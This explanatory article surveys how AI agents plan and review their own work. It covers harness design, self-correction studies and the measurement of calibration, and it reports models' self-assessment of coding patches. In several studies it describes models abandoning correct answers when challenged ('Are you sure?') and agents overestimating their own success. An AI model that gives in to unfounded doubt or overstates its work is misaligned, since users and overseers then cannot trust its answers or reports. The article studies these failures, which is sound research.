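# Can language models judge their own reasoning? Reflection and planning stages in AI agents

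## How are planning and reflection built into an agent?

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps, calling tools and reading what they return. Coding agents, which edit and run software, are common; others search the web, answer customers or operate a computer through its screen. Developers often make the model work in set stages, in which it writes a plan, acts on it, then reviews and corrects the result. Each stage adds time and expense, and the review is worthwhile only if the model can tell good work from bad.

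A language model on its own only takes in text and produces text. Hugging Face's glossary, *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026), describes a model that answers one prompt and stops, with no loop and no memory between calls. The model can write a request to open a file, but another program, called the harness, has to open it. The harness builds each prompt, runs the tools the model requests, adds the results to the next prompt and applies the rule for stopping. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a model plus a harness. Many developers also call the harness a "scaffold", though Hugging Face uses that word only for the instructions and tool descriptions that the model works from.

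The model keeps nothing between calls, so beyond its training it has only the text that the harness sends. A planning or reflection stage is therefore usually a prompt with a particular instruction and a selection of earlier text. The harness may run the stages in a fixed order, or the model may choose when to plan and when to look back. Anthropic's December 2024 guide *Building effective agents* calls the fixed kind a workflow and reserves "agent" for systems in which the model directs its own steps. Most writers use "agent" for both.

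Some models plan and review a good deal without a harness that tells them to. Developers train reasoning models to write a long stretch of thinking before they answer or act, and in that thinking a model can try out several answers before it settles on one. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 were early examples. In *Learning When to Plan*, Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2026) attribute the gains of such models to reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. This form of training rewards outputs that score well.

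### One bug, five stages

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* uses as an illustration a login system that lets people in when the password field is empty. Suppose the faulty line amounts to "if there is a password and it is wrong, refuse entry". When there is no password the condition fails, and the system refuses nobody. A harness with every stage switched on would handle the bug like this:

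| Stage | Text that enters | Text that leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Think | Instructions, the list of tools, the bug report | Free reasoning: the check probably skips empty passwords |
| Plan | The same, plus the reasoning | Steps: find the login check, change the condition, run the tests |
| Act | The same, plus the plan | A request to open the file; then, once the harness has pasted in its contents, a request to edit the line |
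| Reflect | The bug report, the edit, an instruction to look for faults, and perhaps test results | A verdict and a critique |
| Revise | The edit and the critique | A new edit, or a decision to keep the old one |

Suppose the first edit adds a rule that rejects blank passwords. This handles the empty field in the bug report, but a login request that omits the password entirely (a null value rather than an empty one) still gets through. The edit is a candidate, a complete solution not yet accepted as final, and the reflection stage should stop it.

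How hard it is for a model to find a mistake in its own work depends on the prompt. In one harness, the model receives the edited line and an instruction to check it again, so it has to notice the missing case using the same knowledge it had when it missed it the first time. In another harness, tests run first. Anthropic's illustration has one test for an empty password and one for a null password, and the prompt would report that the second had failed. The model would then know that something is wrong and only have to work out why.

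These stages need not be separate calls to the model. In the design of Paglieri and colleagues, a single output contains an optional plan followed by an action. The harness splits the text, carries out the action and keeps the plan in the prompt for later steps. The paper treats deciding whether to plan, planning and acting as three policies, but this is only a way to describe one model's output. Each stage can also be a separate agent, as in a system that an engineer at Anthropic described in March 2026. A planner expands a request of one to four sentences into a full product specification, a generator builds the application, and an evaluator clicks through the running program and grades it. The three agents communicate through files. In the first version, the generator and evaluator also agreed in writing on what "done" would mean before each chunk of work.

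With either arrangement, it is unclear whether the model can judge its own work reliably enough to accept good fixes and reject bad ones, and whether a separate stage adds anything to the model's own thinking. The second question is worth revisiting because, as the Anthropic engineer explains, developers add each part of a harness because they believe the model would fail without it, and such beliefs go out of date as models improve.

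### Where the stages came from

Four designs from 2022 and 2023 made these stages common. All four worked by prompting alone, on models far weaker than today's.

*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) lets a model write thoughts as well as actions. A thought adds text to the prompt for later steps, but it doesn't affect the outside world or return an observation. On questions that needed research, the model wrote a thought, took an action such as a Wikipedia search, and received the resulting text before writing the next thought. In household games and online shopping, where a task can take many actions, the model chose when to write a thought, and thoughts were sparse. ReAct is often summarised as reasoning before every action, which describes the research tasks but not these longer ones. It has no separate reflection stage, but any thought after the first can respond to a new observation,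 for instance by rewording a search that found nothing useful.

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2023) designed *Plan-and-Solve Prompting* to stop models from skipping steps in arithmetic problems. They replaced the usual cue at the time, "Let's think step by step", with a request to understand the problem, devise a plan and then carry it out. The model writes the plan and solution in one go, and a second prompt only extracts the final answer. The plan is never reviewed, and the model gets no outside feedback.

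*Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) centers on review. One model is prompted in turn to write a draft, critique it, and revise it. The critique prompt includes examples of useful feedback, which name a specific passage and a concrete change. In one illustration, the draft is a program that adds the numbers from 1 to *N* in a loop. When critiquing it, the model notes that the loop is slow and suggests the formula *N*(*N* + 1)/2, which it then uses in the revision. Each revision prompt includes all earlier drafts and critiques. The cycle ends after a set number of rounds or when a critique contains a signal to stop. The reflection step receives only the task and the model's own text.

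*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) applies the idea to whole attempts. An actor attempts the task and an evaluator scores the attempt. If it fails, a third component reads the record and the score, then writes a lesson in plain language. The harness stores the most recent lessons, usually one to three, and restarts the task with them in the prompt. The model's weights do not change. In one example, an agent in a simulated room must examine a mug under a desk lamp. It picks up the mug from desk 1, goes to desk 2 and tries to turn on the lamp there, but fails. The stored lesson records that the lamp was on desk 1. On the second attempt, the agent goes straight to that desk, takes the mug and turns on the lamp.

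The evaluator in Reflexion relied on different information for each task, which matters for later arguments. For trivia questions, it compared the agent's answer with the correct one. In the household games, sometimes a model call judged success or failure, and sometimes a fixed rule counted the attempt as failed if the agent repeated an action and got the same response more than three times, or took more than thirty actions. For programming, the model wrote up to six tests and the harness ran them. Both Self-Refine and Reflexion reported gains, but other researchers soon disputed where the gains came from.

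Agents still routinely use the loop of drafting and critique. Anthropic's *Common workflow patterns for AI agents* (2026) calls it evaluator-optimizer and lists it as one of three patterns that cover the vast majority of what Anthropic's customers run in production.

### New information or a second reading

Most of the evidence on reflection depends on what information the reviewing model has. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) introduced the term intrinsic self-correction for revision by the model alone, without external feedback. External feedback is information that the model did not generate by reasoning alone, such as a test result, a tool's output or a person's correction.

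Self-Refine is intrinsic. Reflexion is harder to classify. *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, a survey by Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), lists its programming and game experiments under feedback from tools, and its trivia experiments under feedback from the correct answer. The survey calls the latter unrealistic because an agent in real use doesn't have the correct answer.

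Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* that a gain with external feedback does not necessarily show that a model can recognise its own mistakes. In the login example, a repair after a failed test shows that the model can fix a fault once something has exposed it, while a repair after rereading without feedback shows that the model also found the fault. Only the rereading tests the model's judgement of its own work, though a developer may be happy with either repair.

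Some feedback is hard to classify as internal or external. When a model writes its own tests, the results are new information, but the model chose what to test. If it never considered a missing password, it will probably write no test for one, and the faulty edit will pass. Feedback from a second model is also hard to classify. Huang and colleagues count it as external, while Kamoi and colleagues put correction across models in a separate category. The second model has different training, but if it only reads the same edit, it has no more evidence about how the program behaves than the first model had. Anthropic advises that an agent needs "ground truth" from its environment at each step, by which it means tool results and executed code.

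### Scoring the checker

Checking an agent's verdict on its own work requires knowing what actually happened. Anthropic distinguishes an agent's transcript, the record of everything it wrote and did, from the outcome, the state of the world at the end. If an agent says it has booked a flight, the outcome is whether the airline's database contains the reservation. A common standard for a bug fix is that the tests that failed before now pass and no other tests have broken.

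Suppose an agent produces fixes for ten bugs, and by that standard five are right and five are wrong. Before seeing any results, the model estimates the probability that each fix is right. The harness accepts every fix given a probability of 50% or above.

| Stated confidence | Right fixes | Wrong fixes | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3 | 2 | Accept |
| 70% | 1 | 1 | Accept |
| 20% | 1 | 2 | Reject |

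A **false acceptance** is a wrong candidate that passes the check. Here three of the five wrong fixes pass, a rate of 60%. A **false rejection** is a right candidate that fails the check. Here one of the five right fixes fails, a rate of 20%. A false acceptance makes the agent stop with the bug still in place, while a false rejection makes it spend another round on a fix that was already good, and it may break that fix.

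Papers differ in which denominator they use. Shinn and colleagues report the share of accepted programs that are wrong, which in this example is three out of seven, or 43%. This figure is not comparable with the 60% because it depends on how many candidates were right to begin with, as well as on the checker.

**Calibration** is how closely stated confidence matches the actual success rate. The average confidence in the table is 65% and the success rate is 50%, so the model is overconfident by 15 points. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), a study of coding agents, uses this difference as one of its measures. An average can hide errors that cancel out, however. The model was overconfident about the fixes it rated at 90%, of which 60% were right, and slightly underconfident about those it rated at 20%, of which a third were right. Expected calibration error avoids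 this problem by averaging the size of the gap in each confidence group, weighted by the group's share of the cases. Here the gaps are 30, 20 and about 13 points, and the weighted average is 23. The Brier score, another common measure, is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the result, with 1 for a right fix and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better, and the model in the table scores 0.295.

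**Discrimination** is how well confidence separates the successes from the failures, whatever the numbers themselves are. The usual measure is AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". *Agentic Self-Awareness* (2026) writes it as

$$\text{AUROC} = P(p^{+} > p^{-}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(p^{+} = p^{-})$$

For the ten fixes, *p*⁺ is the confidence in a randomly chosen right fix, and *p*⁻ is the confidence in a randomly chosen wrong one. There are 25 pairs of a right fix and a wrong one. The right fix has the higher confidence in 11 pairs and ties in 9. Each tie counts as half, so the AUROC is (11 + 4.5)/25, or 0.62. Random guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

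A model can be well calibrated but bad at telling right fixes from wrong ones, or the reverse. If the model had answered 50% for all ten fixes, its calibration would be perfect and its Brier score would improve to 0.25, but its AUROC would be 0.5, so its answers would not help in choosing which fixes to keep. If it had given 99% to every right fix and 98% to every wrong one, its AUROC would be 1, yet the harness would have accepted all ten. A developer with some past results could correct this second case by raising the acceptance threshold to 99%, but no threshold would help in the first.

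## Does a second look improve an answer?

The papers that introduced Self-Refine and Reflexion in 2023 reported large gains. Madaan and colleagues reported that Self-Refine improved results by an average of about 20 percentage points across seven tasks. Shinn and colleagues credited Reflexion with gains of 22 points in the household games, 20 on trivia questions and up to 11 on programming problems. The Self-Refine gains varied widely by task, however. They were large on matters of style but almost zero in maths, where Madaan and colleagues noted that the model usually found nothing to fix when it critiqued its answers.

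### Gains that needed the answer key

Huang and colleagues concentrated on reasoning, and began by asking why a model that can correct its answer did not give the right one in the first place. They chose three sets of questions on which earlier work had reported gains: 1,319 grade-school maths problems from GSM8K, 1,221 multiple-choice questions about everyday life from CommonSenseQA, and 100 trivia questions from HotpotQA that each draw on several facts. GPT-3.5 answered all of them, and GPT-4 answered a sample of 200 from each of the two larger sets. The model gave an answer, reviewed it for problems, then answered again with the review in its prompt. It could go through this twice.

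The loop ran in two versions. In one, the harness compared each answer with the correct one and ended the loop when they matched. In the other, the correct answers were not supplied, and the model had to decide for itself whether to keep its answer.

| Accuracy (%) | First answer | With answer key | No key, one round | No key, two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 84.3 | 75.1 | 74.7 |
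| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 89.7 | 38.1 | 41.8 |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0 | 29.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 97.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 79.5 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0 | 59.0 | 49.0 | 43.0 |

If an answer key is used to keep the model from reconsidering right answers, a second look can't lower accuracy. Even random guessing would raise it. CommonSenseQA questions have five options, so a guesser who rules out each failed option has a 50% chance of finding the right one within two more tries. Applied to GPT-3.5's errors, this would raise accuracy from 75.8% to 87.9%, close to the 89.7% in the table. Reflexion's trivia experiments relied on the same kind of key.

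Without the answer key, no score in the table rose. On GSM8K, GPT-3.5 kept its first answer about three quarters of the time, and when it changed an answer, it was more likely to make a right answer wrong than to correct a wrong one. It changed its answers far more often on CommonSenseQA. Huang and colleagues suggest that the wrong options there often seem somewhat relevant, so asking the model to find problems with its answer leads it to switch to one of them.

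Review also costs money. One round takes three calls to the model and two rounds take five, and a developer could use those calls for fresh attempts instead. One way to do this is self-consistency, in which the harness samples several answers and takes the most common. Huang and colleagues compared this with debate, in which copies of GPT-3.5 criticise one another's answers. With nine responses each, voting scored 88.2% on GSM8K and debate 83.0%. They did not run the same comparison for a single model reviewing itself, but review is very unlikely to have beaten voting, because GPT-3.5 scored lower after review than on its first answers, and voting scored well above those first answers. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (Tie et al., 2025) reports that self-correction can help on a later benchmark, but that plain step-by-step reasoning has competitive accuracy and efficiency.

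Part of Self-Refine's success came from its feedback prompt, which gave fuller instructions than the first prompt. One of its tasks was to write text containing a long list of required words. When Huang and colleagues reran this task with the original prompts, the score rose from 53.0 to 61.1 over seven calls. When they moved the fuller instructions into the first prompt, a single call scored 81.8, and adding the review lowered the score to 75.1.

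In a 2024 survey, Kamoi and colleagues found no study in which prompting alone had made a model correct itself on general tasks. In the studies they reviewed, self-correction worked with reliable external feedback, with large-scale training, or on a few tasks unusually well suited to review, such as those whose answers split into parts.

### Wording and randomness

A prompt that asks a model to find problems with its answer implies that there are some. In *Large Language Models Have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability*, Liu, Nassereldine and colleagues (2024) attribute part of the failure of self-correction to such wording. In one of their examples, a model is asked where you can find a snake in tall grass and picks "field". When told to find problems with this answer and improve it, the model says that snakes also live in forests and switches to "tropical forest". When asked only whether the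 answer is the most appropriate one, it keeps "field".

They also suspected temperature, the setting that controls how randomly the model chooses each word. At temperature zero, the model always chooses the most probable word. Suppose it has reviewed a right answer and assigns a probability of 90% to the verdict "correct". It will wrongly reject the answer one time in ten at temperature 1, but never at temperature zero. Huang and colleagues had run GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 at temperature 1.

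With neutral prompts and temperature zero, the collapse on CommonSenseQA disappeared, but accuracy barely improved. GPT-3.5 went from 75.92% to 76.00%, which is one more right answer out of 1,221 questions. When it gave its reasons before its verdict, it reached 76.49%, or seven more. Liu and colleagues also tried starting from an answer written without any reasoning. Review with reasons first raised accuracy from 75.35% to 75.92%, the same score as a single answer with reasoning and no review.

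Huang and colleagues tested three wordings of the review request on GPT-4-Turbo and Llama-2 at temperature zero. On GSM8K, Llama-2's accuracy fell from 62.0% to 43.5% in one round when it was asked to report any serious problems, but only to 58.0% when it was asked to verify the answer. GPT-4-Turbo went from 91.5% to 91.0% when asked to verify, a difference of one answer in 200. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, found much the same in a larger test. It gave 11 open-weight models five review instructions, holding fixed their first answers to a set of yes-or-no reading questions. Average accuracy fell under all five instructions, though least under the neutral one, and the more forceful instructions to switch made more answers wrong than they corrected. Wording therefore explains much of the size of the loss, but neither study gives a reason to expect a sizeable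 gain from neutral wording alone.

A doubtful user can have the same effect as a leading prompt. In the FlipFlop experiment, Laban and colleagues (2023) had ten models answer classification questions, then challenged them with phrases such as "Are you sure?" that carried no information about the question. On average, the models changed their answer 46% of the time, and accuracy fell for every model, by an average of 17%.

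*Self-Reflection in LLM Agents* (Renze and Guven, 2024) found that reflection improved the scores of nine models on multiple-choice questions. This seems to contradict the earlier result, but the agents reflected only on questions they had already got wrong. As with the answer key, reflection could not change a right answer to a wrong one, and the agent knew from the start that its first answer was wrong.

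*Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) measures how much it helps a model to know whether its first answer was right. Five models were told this, but not the correct answer, and then revised. All five did better than after ordinary self-reflection, by between 1.1 points (DeepSeek-R1) and 7.4 points (GPT-4o). The questions had four options, so a model that drops its rejected answer and guesses among the rest will fix a third of its errors on average. A repair rate has to be well above a third to be much evidence of reasoning.

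### The break-even rule

Whether review helps depends on how often it repairs wrong answers, how often it damages right ones, and how many of each there are. Let *a* be the share of answers that are right before the review. Let *g* be the repair rate, the share of wrong answers that the review turns right, and *h* the damage rate, the share of right answers that it turns wrong. After one round, the right answers are those that survived plus those that the review repaired:

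$$a' = a(1-h) + (1-a)g$$

Subtracting *a* gives the change in accuracy, (1 − *a*)*g* − *ah*. It is positive only if

$$\frac{g}{h} > \frac{a}{1-a}$$

The right-hand side is the initial ratio of right to wrong answers. Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, points out that this ratio rises steeply with initial accuracy. A model that is right 75% of the time breaks even when its repair rate is three times its damage rate, while a model that is right 95% of the time needs a repair rate nineteen times its damage rate.

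Suppose a reviewer corrects 15% of wrong answers and makes 5% of right ones wrong. If half the answers are right to begin with, accuracy rises from 0.50 to 0.475 + 0.075 = 0.55. If 80% are right to begin with, accuracy falls from 0.80 to 0.76 + 0.03 = 0.79, because the same reviewer has more right answers to spoil and fewer wrong ones to fix.

Repeated rounds at these rates move accuracy towards a fixed level, the point at which repairs and damage cancel out:

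$$a^{*} = \frac{g}{g+h} = \frac{0.15}{0.20} = 0.75$$

Each round moves accuracy a fifth of the remaining distance to 0.75, since *g* + *h* = 0.2. Accuracy rises from 0.50 to 0.55, 0.59 and then 0.622 over three rounds, while a starting accuracy of 0.80 falls gradually toward 0.75.

GPT-4 first answered 191 of 200 GSM8K questions correctly, so by this rule it had to repair wrong answers at about 21 times the rate it broke right ones to keep its score from falling. After one round of review, it had 183 right. Reitich shows that it could have repaired none and broken 8, repaired all 9 and broken 17, or anything in between. The published accuracies therefore don't show whether GPT-4 could repair any of its maths errors when reviewing without the answer key.

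Studies that report both the share of wrong answers a review fixes and the share of right answers it spoils show that either rate can mislead on its own. In Zhang's tests, Llama-3.1-70B fixed 35% of its wrong answers to the yes-or-no reading questions and spoiled only 5.4% of its right ones. Its accuracy still fell by 1.1 points, because 89% of its answers had been right. Stav and colleagues report the reverse for Claude Haiku 4.5 on multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. By their figures, the review spoiled 77% of the model's right answers, yet accuracy rose from 11.0% to 13.5%. Because so few answers were right to begin with, guessing again could have done as well.

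Evidence for the assumption that the rates are constant is mixed. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) derives the same fixed level and reports a direct check with Llama3-8B-Instruct. The experimenters varied the share of right first answers from 0% to 100%, and repeated review brought accuracy to the same final value each time. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) reports experiments in which the rates changed. Over successive rounds, models flagged more of their wrong answers but also increasingly failed to recognise right ones, which amounts to a damage rate that rises with every round, and they ended up breaking more answers than they fixed.

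The repair rate also depends on which errors remain. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026), GPT-3.5 reached a repair rate of 68% over three rounds, while a stronger DeepSeek model reached 20% in the first round and did not improve after that. The paper's explanation is that 62% of GPT-3.5's errors were calculation slips, which a model can catch by checking carefully, compared with 22% of DeepSeek's. If this holds generally, a better model has more right answers to lose, and its wrong answers are harder to repair.

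Other text in the prompt can change how often revision breaks a correct answer. Reitich had a model revise 357 programs that already passed their tests, and the revisions broke 28 of them. When the prompt also included material from another model, with the same instruction and tests, the revisions broke 100.

### Repairs that only make an answer readable

To score thousands of responses, researchers use a program that looks for the final answer in the model's text. If the text ends before the answer appears, the program marks the response wrong. A second turn gives the model another chance to state the answer it had already worked out, which then counts as a correction. A right answer can also be marked wrong after a second turn if the model writes a long review and never restates it.

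*The Calibration Floor* (Chen, Qu and Wang, 2026) splits the change in accuracy after review into cases where the scoring program could read both the original and the revised answer and cases where it could read only one. The study mostly tested models of 12 billion parameters or fewer. Where a meaningful share of answers was unreadable, readability accounted for more of the change than any difference in the answers themselves. With the same models and tasks, one set of prompts made review look harmful and another made it look helpful. In a small check of two much larger models, covering five combinations of task and model, the apparent gains reached 27.5 points, although the cases with two readable answers contributed nothing.

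Zhang found that one round of revision raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on GSM8K from 17.4% to 43.0%. But Meta, which made the model, reports a score of about 84% on that test, so many of the first answers were probably marked wrong because of the prompt format or a tight length limit. Zhang found responses from other models that had hit such a limit. These problems may also have affected Zhang's overall tally, in which revision lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 settings on the reading questions, 10 of 28 on GSM8K and 9 of 26 on a test of causal inference.

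### Tests from 2025 and 2026

The largest drops in accuracy come from older models. GPT-3.5's drop on CommonSenseQA, the FlipFlop results and the work on temperature all date from 2023 and 2024. In newer experiments, the reviewing model more often changes too little.

*ReFlect*, by a different Huang (2026), reports a pilot with Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, both open-weight models from 2024. Every three steps, the model worked through a checklist covering the state of the task, consistency, assumptions, direction and what to do next. The tasks ranged from repairing software to planning household chores, with 60 problems for each model and method. The checklist did not beat either plain reasoning or a ReAct loop in any of the six task areas. Of 100 reflections that Huang examined, 90 were boilerplate reporting no issues. Reflection changed the answer in one of Qwen's 60 runs and none of Llama's.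 It also took up space, which cut short a quarter of Llama's runs. Both rates in the break-even rule were close to zero, so the stage added computation without a benefit. The sample is small, however, and Huang estimates that the true rate of changed answers could be as high as 8.9%.

In *Illusions of Reflection*, Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025) tested eight models, including reasoning models, on a task with no single right answer. They asked each model to write four valid scientific test items under a set of rules, then to critique and revise them. The first attempt produced about one valid item on average, and the revision added about one more. The revised items often broke the same rule as before, so the gain may come more from another attempt than from the critique. The reasoning models did no better than the others.

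Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) report a more favourable result in *Training-Free Inference-Time Self-Reflection*. They had DeepSeek-v4-flash critique its answer in a loop, which it could end by replying CONFIRMED. They compared this method with a single answer and with a vote among three answers, using 500 questions from each of three tests, including BBH, a mixture of reasoning puzzles, and MATH, a set of competition problems.

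| Accuracy (%) | BBH | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 73.8 | 93.6 | 26.2 |
| Vote among three | 74.5 | 96.8 | 35.6 |
| Reflection with early stopping | 74.0 | 97.8 | 40.4 |

The loop needed about two generations per question, fewer than the vote, but its one-point lead over voting on GSM8K is well within the margin of error. A score of 26.2% on MATH is surprisingly low for a 2026 model, since leading models of 2024 solved most of that test. Some of the 14-point gain may therefore come from answers that the scoring program could not read the first time.

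On BBH, Yu and colleagues also recorded which answers the model confirmed. It correctly accepted 68% of all answers, wrongly accepted 16%, correctly sent back 10% and wrongly sent back 6%. They call the signal calibrated, but the model accepted 62% of the wrong answers, which left little room for improvement, and accuracy barely changed.

Stav and colleagues found the clearest gains from review on problems whose answers are hard to find but easy to check. Their example is Boolean satisfiability, in which the model must choose true or false for each variable so that a long logical formula comes out true. Checking a proposed solution takes only one pass through the formula. After review, Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy rose from 75.6% to 93.6%, with no right answers changed to wrong ones, and Gemini 3 Pro Preview's rose from 97% to 100%. On the multiple-choice part of a general reasoning test,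 Haiku corrected a wrong answer in 12.75% of all cases but replaced a right answer with a wrong one in 13.25%. Stav and colleagues did not compare review with sampling several answers, which might have produced even the large gains with less computation.

Tests on the latest proprietary models are scarce. In *AstroAlertBench* (2026), models classified astronomical events from images and data, then took a second pass. Claude Opus 4.7 improved significantly and changed no correct answers to wrong ones. GPT-5.4 did not improve significantly, and without its thinking mode it changed 30% of its correct answers to wrong ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older model, showed no change in either direction. The percentages are multiples of one thirty-fifth, which suggests a sample of only about 35 cases.

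Hwang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *SIRIS*, provide a larger test, published in November 2026. Thirteen models had to choose the best of four designs for a system that runs language models. They could consult a simulator, but the researchers had planted a flaw in it. In half of the 58 problems the flaw changed the simulator's figures without affecting which design was best, and in the other half it led the simulator to recommend the wrong one. After choosing, the model received a request to review its choice and name any flaw that mattered. Each model attempted every problem three times, for a total of 174 choices. These are the results for six of them:

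| Model | Right at first | Repaired | Broken | Right after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 153 | 14 | 1 | 166 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 137 | 14 | 1 | 150 |
| Grok 4.7 | 102 | 23 | 9 | 116 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89 | 31 | 10 | 110 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 89 | 17 | 15 | 91 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 87 | 0 | 1 | 86 |

Twelve of the thirteen models became more accurate after a second look. GPT-6 Astra is the most interesting case because it started at 88% accuracy, where a model improves only if its repair rate is more than seven times its damage rate. It repaired two thirds of its errors and broke fewer than 1% of its right choices, far exceeding that ratio. Most of its errors had been overreactions, in which it noticed the flaw and rejected a recommendation that was still sound. On review, it reversed the rejection.

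The review involved more than a second reading, because the request hinted that the simulator might have a flaw and the model could open files it had skipped the first time. GPT-5.6 Sol had looked at the faulty code in only 4% of first turns but in 80% of conversations by the end, so some of its repairs probably came from reading code it had not read before. This cannot explain the gain by GPT-6 Astra, which had read that code in every first turn. But Hwang and colleagues did not have any model make a fresh attempt with the same extra computing, which might have fixed as many errors as the review.

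## Can a model tell whether it has succeeded?

A model that cannot fix its mistakes may still be able to tell when it has probably made one. That would be useful on its own, because the harness could accept the work the model is sure of and send the rest to a person.

### Asking a model about its own answers

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tested this on Anthropic models with up to 52 billion parameters. They measured two probabilities they called P(True) and P(IK).

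P(True) is the probability a model assigns to a particular answer being right. Kadavath and colleagues had the model answer a question, then showed it the question and its answer in a new prompt and asked whether the answer was (A) true or (B) false. They measured the probability the model assigned to "(A)" as its reply, instead of asking it to state a number.

P(IK), where IK stands for "I know", is the probability that the model will answer a question correctly, estimated before it proposes any answer. The model needed training to make this estimate. Kadavath and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each of a large set of trivia questions. If 20 of the 30 were right, the training data contained 20 copies of the question labelled as known and 10 labelled as unknown. An extra output attached to the model learned to predict the label.

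Answers to which the largest model gave a P(True) above 50% were far more likely to be right than its answers overall, and this advantage grew with model size. With no worked examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually near 50%. Adding 20 examples mainly improved calibration rather than AUROC. Showing the model five of its own answers to the same question before asking about one of them also helped, though less for maths and code than for short answers.

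P(IK) reached an AUROC of 0.86 on new trivia questions. Its performance on other tasks was uneven, with 0.93 on arithmetic but only 0.62 on the maths problems of GSM8K, and its calibration on new tasks was often poor. P(IK) also responded to evidence in the prompt. For a question about which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, it rose from 18% to 78% when the prompt included a Wikipedia article with the answer. To check whether the model might only be learning which questions are hard for everyone, Kadavath and colleagues compared two models of similar ability with different training data. Each was somewhat better at predicting its own successes than the other's.

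### Predicted and actual success on coding tasks

An agent's success depends on many steps rather than one recalled fact. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues asked agents to estimate the probability that a whole coding task would succeed. They drew 100 tasks at random from SWE-bench Pro, a collection of software problems whose solutions change an average of 107 lines across about four files. Agents built on GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 attempted the tasks. A separate agent built on the same model then estimated the chance of success before the work began, partway through, or after the patch (the finished set of edits) was in place.

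The judging agent could read files, search the code and look through its history, but it could not run the code or its tests. The experiment therefore measures what a model can tell by reading.

| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Predicted before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Predicted after the work | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| AUROC before | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
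| AUROC after | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |

All three models overestimated how often they would succeed by at least a factor of two. Large overestimates were also more common than large underestimates. Across all models and prompts, 62% of the estimates for failed tasks were 70% or higher, while only 11% of the estimates for successful tasks were below 30%.

The AUROC figures are close to chance, and with only 100 tasks they are imprecise. For estimates made after the work, the 95% intervals are 0.46 to 0.70 for GPT and 0.42 to 0.67 for Claude, and both include 0.5, the score expected from guessing. All three models scored slightly higher before the work, when they had less information, but these intervals are just as wide (0.50 to 0.75 for GPT, 0.49 to 0.78 for Claude). The data do not show that seeing the patch made the models' judgement worse, but there is no sign that it helped.

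Kaddour and colleagues suspect that seeing a plausible patch raises the model's confidence. In one task, an agent had to add a dark-mode setting to a web browser. Before the agent started, the judge estimated a 45% chance of success because the exact name of the setting would be hard to find without an outside reference. After seeing a tidy patch, the judge estimated 82%, but the patch failed.

Confidence measured partway through a run was no more useful. The judge saw the record of the run at 25%, 50% and 75% of its steps. Its confidence fell in 71% of GPT's runs and 97% of Claude's, and Claude's average dropped from 58% to 37% and then to 17%, which is below its actual success rate. But confidence fell in both successful and failed runs, and the averages for the two groups stayed within five points. Claude's confidence fell slightly further in the runs that succeeded. A harness that stopped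 a run whenever confidence dropped would have been about as likely to stop a successful run as a failing one. Gemini may be an exception, since its AUROC rose from 0.49 to 0.64 as the runs progressed.

A model might also be lenient because the work is its own. To test this, Kaddour and colleagues had GPT and Gemini judge their own and each other's patches, on a sample of 25. On average, GPT gave its own patches a 74% chance of success and Gemini's 51%. Gemini gave its own 72% and GPT's 91%. Both models preferred GPT's patches, which did succeed more often in the full set. Both were overconfident about both sets of patches, so favouritism cannot be the main cause.

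### What a bug-finding prompt adds

Kaddour and colleagues also tried a prompt that instructed the judge to look for bugs, edge cases and gaps before giving its estimate. In one task, a patch that was meant to make a library catalogue return an extra identifier with its search results failed. The judge with the ordinary prompt rated the one-line addition as sensible and gave it an 85% chance of success. The judge with the bug-hunting prompt traced the data further, found that a later function would drop the new field, and gave the patch a 25% chance.

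Kaddour and colleagues found that the bug-finding prompt cut overconfidence by 13 to 15 points overall and gave the best calibration of any prompt they tested. But when most patches are wrong, any prompt that lowers a model's confidence will improve calibration, even if it doesn't help the model find faults. They therefore compared how far confidence fell for correct and incorrect patches. A prompt that helps the model find real faults should lower its confidence more when the patch is incorrect.

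| | Fall for right patches | Fall for wrong patches | AUROC, ordinary prompt | AUROC, bug-finding prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 11 points | 12 points | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 5 points | 18 points | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 points | 16 points | 0.55 | 0.64 |

The prompt lowered all of GPT's estimates by about the same amount. It seems to have added some information to Gemini's and Claude's estimates, although neither difference is statistically significant (*p* = 0.18 and 0.09).

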